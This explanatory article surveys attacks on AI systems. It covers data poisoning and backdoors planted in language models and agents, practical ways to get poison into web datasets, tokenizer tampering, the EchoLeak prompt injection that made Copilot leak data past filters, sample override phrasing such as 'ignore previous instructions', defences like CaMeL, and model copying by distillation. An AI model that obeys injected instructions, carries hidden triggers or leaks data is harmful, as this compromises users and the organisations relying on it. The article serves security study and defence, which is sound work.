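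The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

### Why the count matters more than the share

If the attack had depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed 0.0035 per cent of its 260 billion tokens, or about 9.1 million. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that is roughly 5,400 documents instead of 250, a number almost anyone could write. At the 0.1 per cent used in earlier studies, it would have needed about 155,000 documents. The same share of the 11-trillion-token training set that NIST's taxonomy gives as an example would be about 6.5 million documents, which few attackers could place on the web unnoticed.

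Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. But doubling the clean text without enlarging the model didn't protect it either. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

Unlike an attacker planting a hidden behaviour, one who wants to make a model worse at everything has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and found that performance on clean text declined as the share rose.

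The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### From gibberish to a harmful command

Making a model write nonsense does limited damage. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

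A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a behaviour that could do harm. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything.

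Most of the poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, which stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. When the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests containing a trigger file path, and in about half of single attempts. When the trigger was the rare string instead, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5 per cent. Poison written as sample conversations, which a filter could spot more easily, was also much less effective, at 3.2 per cent even with the file paths.

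But 0.1 per cent meant roughly 500,000 short documents in this experiment. With 250 documents, no model that Hu and colleagues tested issued the command. With 2,500, one 4-billion-weight model did so for 1.4 per cent of requests containing the rare string, but the rate was only 0.8 per cent in a run with 50,000, so the results at this level are mostly noise. The figure of 250 therefore seems to apply to a very simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in a model during fine-tuning, supports this. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

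Hu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive later training. They trained every model on clean data in three further stages, using first sample answers, then human preferences, then tasks that a computer can mark. In the 4-billion-weight model, the backdoor's success rate with file paths was 92.0 per cent after the first of these stages and 92.7 per cent after the last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors that made models write insecure code stayed active through safety training.

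In other studies, further training weakened the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues gave one model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable. The difference may be due to the trigger. A preference for one company can affect any answer about it, so ordinary training has more chances to weaken it than to weaken a behaviour that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

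How a model's size affects its vulnerability is still an open question. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but could not afford to train one. A collection described below includes backdoored models with 70 billion weights, which show that a large model can carry a backdoor. But their makers added the backdoors by fine-tuning, so these models don't show how many web pages it would take to plant one.

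### Getting poison into a dataset

In these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get it there through the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways to do so.

The first way to plant poisoned images is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Each user of the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, so a domain's new owner controls what it sends them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. They replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets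 and logged the visitors, without serving any poisoned images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, though Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably reduce that. They made no edits themselves. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found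 none.

Since then, the publishers of six of the datasets have added cryptographic fingerprints of the images, and the most popular download tool can check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. The check also discards usable images, because it rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

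Graf and colleagues studied a source of text that is malicious from the start, which fingerprints cannot catch: the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The chance that a comment attempted on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

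0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

This estimate probably makes the gibberish attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words of normal English, while the documents in the 2025 study were much longer and full of random tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. So the one attack known to work with 250 documents is among the easier ones to remove. The plain prose that Hu and colleagues used is harder to filter but takes far more documents. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, since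 anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

### Files that come with a model

Most organisations download a pre-trained model instead of pre-training their own. They often get it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts nearly three million public model repositories. Each download consists of several files.

Some file formats, the best known being Python's pickle, can hold program code as well as weights. Loading a pickle file can run instructions stored inside it, so a doctored model file may take over a computer before anyone uses the model. This is a conventional supply-chain flaw. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) points out that the instructions are in the file, so scanners can at least try to find them. Newer formats such as SafeTensors avoid the problem by storing only the weights.

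The security company HiddenLayer found a way to tamper with a model that works even with SafeTensors. A language model outputs a series of numbers, one for each token, and a tokenizer file translates them into text. Changing one entry in that file can change what an agent does. For example, an attacker can replace the text of a command that lists files with the text of a command that deletes a file. The model still outputs the right number, but the agent deletes the file. The change survives fine-tuning because fine-tuning alters only the weights. According to Holmes, no public scanner checked for this kind of tampering in May 2026.

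Even so, a tokenizer file is readable text, so anyone who has the original can compare it with the altered copy, find the changed entry and restore it. Publishers can also sign their files cryptographically so that altered copies fail to load. Holmes recommends this and says the tools are ready but the AI industry has not adopted them consistently.

A signature does not protect against a learned backdoor. It proves that the weights came from the publisher unchanged, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text. Reading the file would not reveal the backdoor either, because neither the trigger nor the command appears in the weights. These limits also apply to adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a model to a new task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor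 in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight model, and 15 were enough for a 7-billion-weight model.

### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. When a request contained no trigger, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

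An inspector can instead try to find the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights to compare ways of doing this. They assumed that the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. The best method added candidate tokens to requests one at a time and counted how often each produced the bad behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. Three methods that searched using the model's gradients never found the planted trigger, and mostly found general-purpose jailbreaks.

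The result of 14 in 28 makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. An inspector could test every single token in a model's vocabulary, but just 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases. Some triggers are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to pieces of text scattered through a conversation, or that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. Hughes and colleagues included models that turned negative whenever a certain famous person came up.

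Another scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, has the model write freely and looks for fragments of poisoned training data that it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with it.

Researchers get much better results when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that signals inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights could be used to tell prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But someone inspecting a suspect model doesn't have prompts known to contain the trigger, so they can't make this comparison.

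Watching what an agent does avoids the need to guess. The detection system in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in its test and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 173 false alarms. The test included only backdoors of the kind the system's makers had studied.

### Removing it

OpenSSL's developers repaired Heartbleed with a few lines of code, and anyone could check that the repair worked. Hughes and colleagues tried to repair their models by cutting out parts of the network, hoping that the backdoor occupied a small area. Removing half of the attention heads, components that relate the words of a text to each other, reduced the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals from 21 to 10 per cent, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge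 test. Removing 90 per cent of the network increased the success rate of another backdoor, which made answers negative, from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent, although the models were by then just guessing on the knowledge test.

The surest remedy is to train a new model without the poisoned documents, but the developer must first find them among billions of others, or the new model may learn the same behaviour. Warning other users is also difficult. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer catalogue similar in role to CVE, listed only 40 vulnerabilities, none from after 2023.

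Hu and colleagues recommend that developers accept some uncertainty about the model and restrict what it can do. Developers can run an agent in a sealed environment with few permissions and have a person approve risky commands. These limits would stop a command that downloads a script from an unknown server. They would help less against a backdoor that makes a coding agent add a different subtle flaw to each program it edits, because no single command would look suspicious. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned web text could plant a behaviour that complex.

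## An email that gave instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker using prompt injection only has to place text where a trained model will read it, and needs no access to the training data. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything, an attack it named EchoLeak.

Copilot is a language-model assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs that can read its user's emails and any files the user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers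 had nothing to install. The details came out on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### From an inbox to the attacker's server

Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. The attack they describe began with the attacker sending an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's classifier for detecting such instructions would have caught a blunt order to ignore everything else, but the email got past it because it was worded like a business request to a human colleague. It also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer.

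The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searches the employee's emails and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. This puts the attacker's email in the same prompt as confidential documents, and the model follows the email's instructions.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The instructions had Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the secret inside the web address, so any computer that opened the link would send the secret to that server. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual link format and missed an alternative one.

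The employee would still have had to click the link. Programs load images automatically, though, so the attacker had the model give the address as the location of an image. Microsoft allowed Copilot's answers to load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and it passed the request on to the attacker.

The incomplete link filter and the Teams service that made requests on an attacker's behalf were conventional flaws. Reddy and Gujral match both to entries in a standard list of web vulnerabilities, where the second is listed as server-side request forgery. Letting a stranger's email into the same prompt as confidential files also violated the old principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. The new flaw was that the model treated a sentence in an email as an instruction.

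Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. However, victims cannot always tell that their data has been stolen. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT, sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

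The programmer Simon Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all need what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Blocking the way out stops the theft, but blocking it completely is hard. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted the web addresses that ChatGPT could open. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher at Radware, which had found ShadowLeak, then bypassed the restriction, and that OpenAI had to issue another fix in December 2025.

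### Commands and data in a database

Web developers had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname. A careless program builds the command by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A visitor could type `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a surname. The first quotation mark in that text ends the name early, and the database receives

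`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every order, and the visitor sees them all. This is an SQL injection. (A later section describes a real one in McKinsey's AI platform.)

The standard repair is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`

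The database interprets this command before it uses the name, which the program supplies separately, so the visitor's text can no longer become part of the command. Whatever the visitor types, the database only compares it with the surnames on file. It finds no customer called "x' OR 'a'='a" and returns nothing.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by the technical director for platforms research at Britain's NCSC, illustrates this with a recruitment system. The system instructs a model to assess whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then gives it the CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one sequence of tokens. A developer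 can label where the CV begins, but the label is also part of that sequence.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C thinks prompt injection is closer to another old problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for the benefit of someone who has less. The sender of the email got Copilot to read company files that the sender had no access to.

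Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who it is acting for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably make that check. Developers can make attacks less likely and less damaging, but he thinks there is a good chance they will never prevent them entirely. He suggests that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

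He wrote the article because his conversations had given him the impression that many security professionals with web application experience thought prompt injection was much the same as SQL injection. A later section covers surveys of what organisations know. The mistake is easy to make because in both cases a system executes data as an instruction.

But somebody who makes this mistake will expect a complete fix to exist. They may buy a product that promises to "stop" prompt injection, assume the problem is solved, and then connect the assistant to the company's payments or email. David C warns against such products. People who make the mistake also concentrate on keeping malicious text away from the model, when it would be safer to assume that some will get through and limit what the model can do then. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many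 websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add language models to most applications.

His argument from how models process text shows that nothing guarantees they will keep instructions separate from data, but finding out how often a well-trained model will confuse the two requires measurement.

### Marking, training and filtering

Some defences try to help the model tell the user's instructions apart from a stranger's text. A developer can put the stranger's text between special markers, or repeat the user's request after it so that the model reads the request last. Both are easy to do. *NOMOS* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. With the request repeated, agents completed almost as many tasks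 as before, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

Developers also train models to give the user's request priority over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, let through only 1.9 per cent of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) then tested it on less predictable tasks that were closer to real work. Attacks succeeded more than four times as often, and the model completed 53.4 per cent of its tasks, down from about 80 per cent. Good results on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a new product is secure.

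Filters look for injected instructions before the model reads them. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the many other ways of saying it, and the EchoLeak email got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that using several different filters should help, because an attacker then has to find wording that gets past all of them. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published defences.

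Checks in ordinary code have worked better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured this code because the developers knew what the secrets were. It is harder for a program to recognise a confidential plan that the model has summarised in new words.

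### Limiting what an agent may do

Other defences assume that the attacker will fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs follow this rule to different degrees, and each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

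The strictest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This might suit a customer-service assistant that finds an order or points to the password page. In another design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a yes or no. If an agent is looking for invoices, a malicious file can then only be mistaken for one. In a third, the agent settles its list of actions before it reads anything, so a document can't add to the list.

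Asking a person to approve sensitive actions is simpler, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot never use emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an employee from using Copilot to compare a new customer's enquiry with the company's price list.

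### How CaMeL works

In 2025, researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which takes the separation further. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code line by line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The first model, the planner, sees this request and a description of the available tools, but none of the user's emails or calendar entries. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be

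```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
text = reader("Format this schedule", schedule)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", text)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the calendar entries as "schedule". In the second line, it passes the entries to the second model, the reader, which can process text but has no tools, and stores the reader's output as "text". The third line sends the email. The planner never receives the entries or the reader's output.

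Suppose someone sends the user a meeting invitation with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Only the reader processes those instructions, and it cannot forward anything. The program also has no line that forwards the inbox. The invitation can still make the reader produce a false schedule, which John Doe will then receive.

To limit that kind of damage, the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it, and anything computed from a value inherits its record. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the organisation's rules. A rule might allow private data to go only to people with permission to read it. If an attacker put a different address into the data and the program used it, the interpreter would block the email.

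CaMeL brings back something like the parameterised query. The planner sets the command first, and the untrusted text supplies the values later. The separation is in the software around the models, so it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

However, CaMeL would not automatically have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot leaked the data through the answer on the user's screen, and a reader summarising the attacker's email could have written the same link. The interpreter would have needed a rule about what an answer may contain. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) had to add such rules to CaMeL for its tests.

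### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent completed 32 of 48 attempts with the rules off and 18 with them on. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with the rules off and 18 with them on. The rules were so strict that they made many tasks impossible, such as paying a bill when the account number comes from a file that the interpreter does not trust.

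In return, the rules stopped every attack, though few had succeeded without them. Across the completed runs for both models, attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 with the rules off and in none of 588 with them on. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the planner's program would never use, so separating the two models was enough to stop it.

This result may understate the value of CaMeL's rules, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to give the agent new instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested attacks that falsify the data an agent relies on. They succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1 per cent against CaMeL with its normal rules. A stricter mode, which also tracks how a value influences the path the program takes, stopped them all. According to the paper, writing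 a complete set of rules would be much harder for a real workplace than for a test.

An agent can also be secure because it does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent used at most two tools before stopping. CaMeL's planner has to write a working program without seeing the data, and a model that does this badly will often stop before completing either the user's task or the attack.

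Better models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial tasks. One CaMeL agent gave work to others, and no rules were in force. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found that an attack can pass from one agent to another even when each follows CaMeL's design. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. An attacker has hidden an order in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent and pastes the summary, including the hidden order, into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the whole message as a request from its user and adds the extra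 email to its program.

This is the same flaw as in the careless SQL program, and the repair is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent one channel for instructions and another for data, and changed the interpreter so that nothing from a tool could enter the instruction channel. In tests based on AgentDojo, they ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with separately protected agents, and never with the two channels.

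Some requests defeat any such design. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. In Garby and colleagues' rerun, the planner twice responded by writing a program that could use any tool the file named, which handed control to whoever had written the file. Their own system lets the planner declare in advance that it will rely on a particular piece of untrusted data. It completed 36 of the 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the attacker had replaced the payment instructions in a file that the user had asked the agent to obey, and nothing about the file's origin distinguished the false version from the real one.

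### How low the risk has become

Companies use email even though some staff will always click on fraudulent links, and an assistant that attackers rarely fool might be worth using too. Attack success rates have fallen far enough to make this a serious argument. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

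In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed in by the user succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time against one version of the model. When the malicious text was in material that an agent read, as it was in EchoLeak, the rates for three versions were between 2.94 and 3.77 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scenarios were independent and the true success rate were 2.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 5 per cent (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result also depends on which attacks the testers chose. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, but they caution that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

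Attackers can also try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, attackers would have succeeded in about 98 per cent of cases within 20 attempts. Some cases therefore seem to resist repeated attempts, while others fail quickly. An average success rate does not show this difference, and attackers will look for the easy cases.

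Whether a rate of 2 or 3 per cent is tolerable depends mostly on what the agent can do. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies and 3 per cent of the attempts work, 30 assistants follow its instructions. That is only a nuisance if the assistants are limited to writing summaries, but it is a disaster if they can make payments. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and another programmer. Tight limits complement low rates because they contain the attacks that the model's training fails to stop. Like Hu and colleagues, Willison (2026) still advises sealing off unattended coding agents, and he would also keep stored passwords out of their reach.

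### Injections on the open web

People have started to plant such instructions outside laboratories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten on live web pages. One was written to make AI systems credit a certain man with the page's content and recommend him as a consultant, and another to make coding agents delete files. A third gave full directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The article names no victims. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks.

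A large company has also admitted to the practice. In December 2026 a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, was answering some of his AI agent's routine requests with a long text that asked the agent for his login name, his computer's internet address, and the agent's task and instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said this was a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did, but the company has not said whether it received any data. The developer's checks indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers, so a defence that trusts material from known suppliers would have let it through.

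## Copying a model or its training data by questioning it

A customer can copy the model behind an AI assistant by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

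Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and technical details attached to the requests, and that in DeepSeek's case these led to particular researchers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while the copying was still going on. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

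None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who was behind it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

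Claude's answers went out through the service's normal output, in response to mostly unremarkable requests, whereas Heartbleed made servers send memory they were never meant to send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. A company studying its sales figures might write the same prompt. It looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which an honest customer could easily reach.

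### Three questions for three unknowns

Some models are simple enough to copy exactly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), using the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and turns the total into a probability.

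Suppose a spam filter uses two inputs, the number of links in an email (x₁) and the number of words in capitals (x₂). It returns the probability p that the email is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is a number the customer can work out from the answer. The right side is a linear equation in the three unknowns w₁, w₂ and b, so three emails are enough:

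- An email with no links and no capitals gets p = 0.1192. The left side is −2, so b = −2.
- An email with one link and no capitals gets p = 0.2689. The left side is −1, so w₁ = 1.
- An email with no links and one word in capitals gets p = 0.7311. The left side is 1, so w₂ = 3.

The customer now has the whole filter and can predict its answer to any other email. A model like this with n inputs has n weights and a constant, so copying it takes n + 1 well-chosen questions. Emails with 0, 1 and 2 links, each with as many capitals as links, would not work here because the third answer follows from the first two.

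### Imitating a language model

A large language model has billions of weights, and its calculations pass through many nonlinear steps, so its answers don't give an attacker simple equations to solve for the weights. Customers also usually see text instead of exact probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using details about probabilities that the service revealed at the time. That layer is a single linear step, so the attack could calculate it with algebra, but it didn't recover the rest of the model.

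Copiers therefore imitate the model's behaviour by training a "student" model to predict the tokens of the "teacher" model's answers, a technique called distillation. The student improves at the kinds of task the questions cover but may learn little else. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, told a US Senate committee in April that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot extract a whole model. She treats stolen weights as the more serious loss (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

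Copiers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, since a correct answer alone doesn't show how to reach it. Many developers hide this reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can be used to select which of its own attempts a student model learns from.

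### How much the copying helped

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the sample answers used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". But a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they contained between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The comparison is more relevant to MiniMax, which made most of the exchanges.

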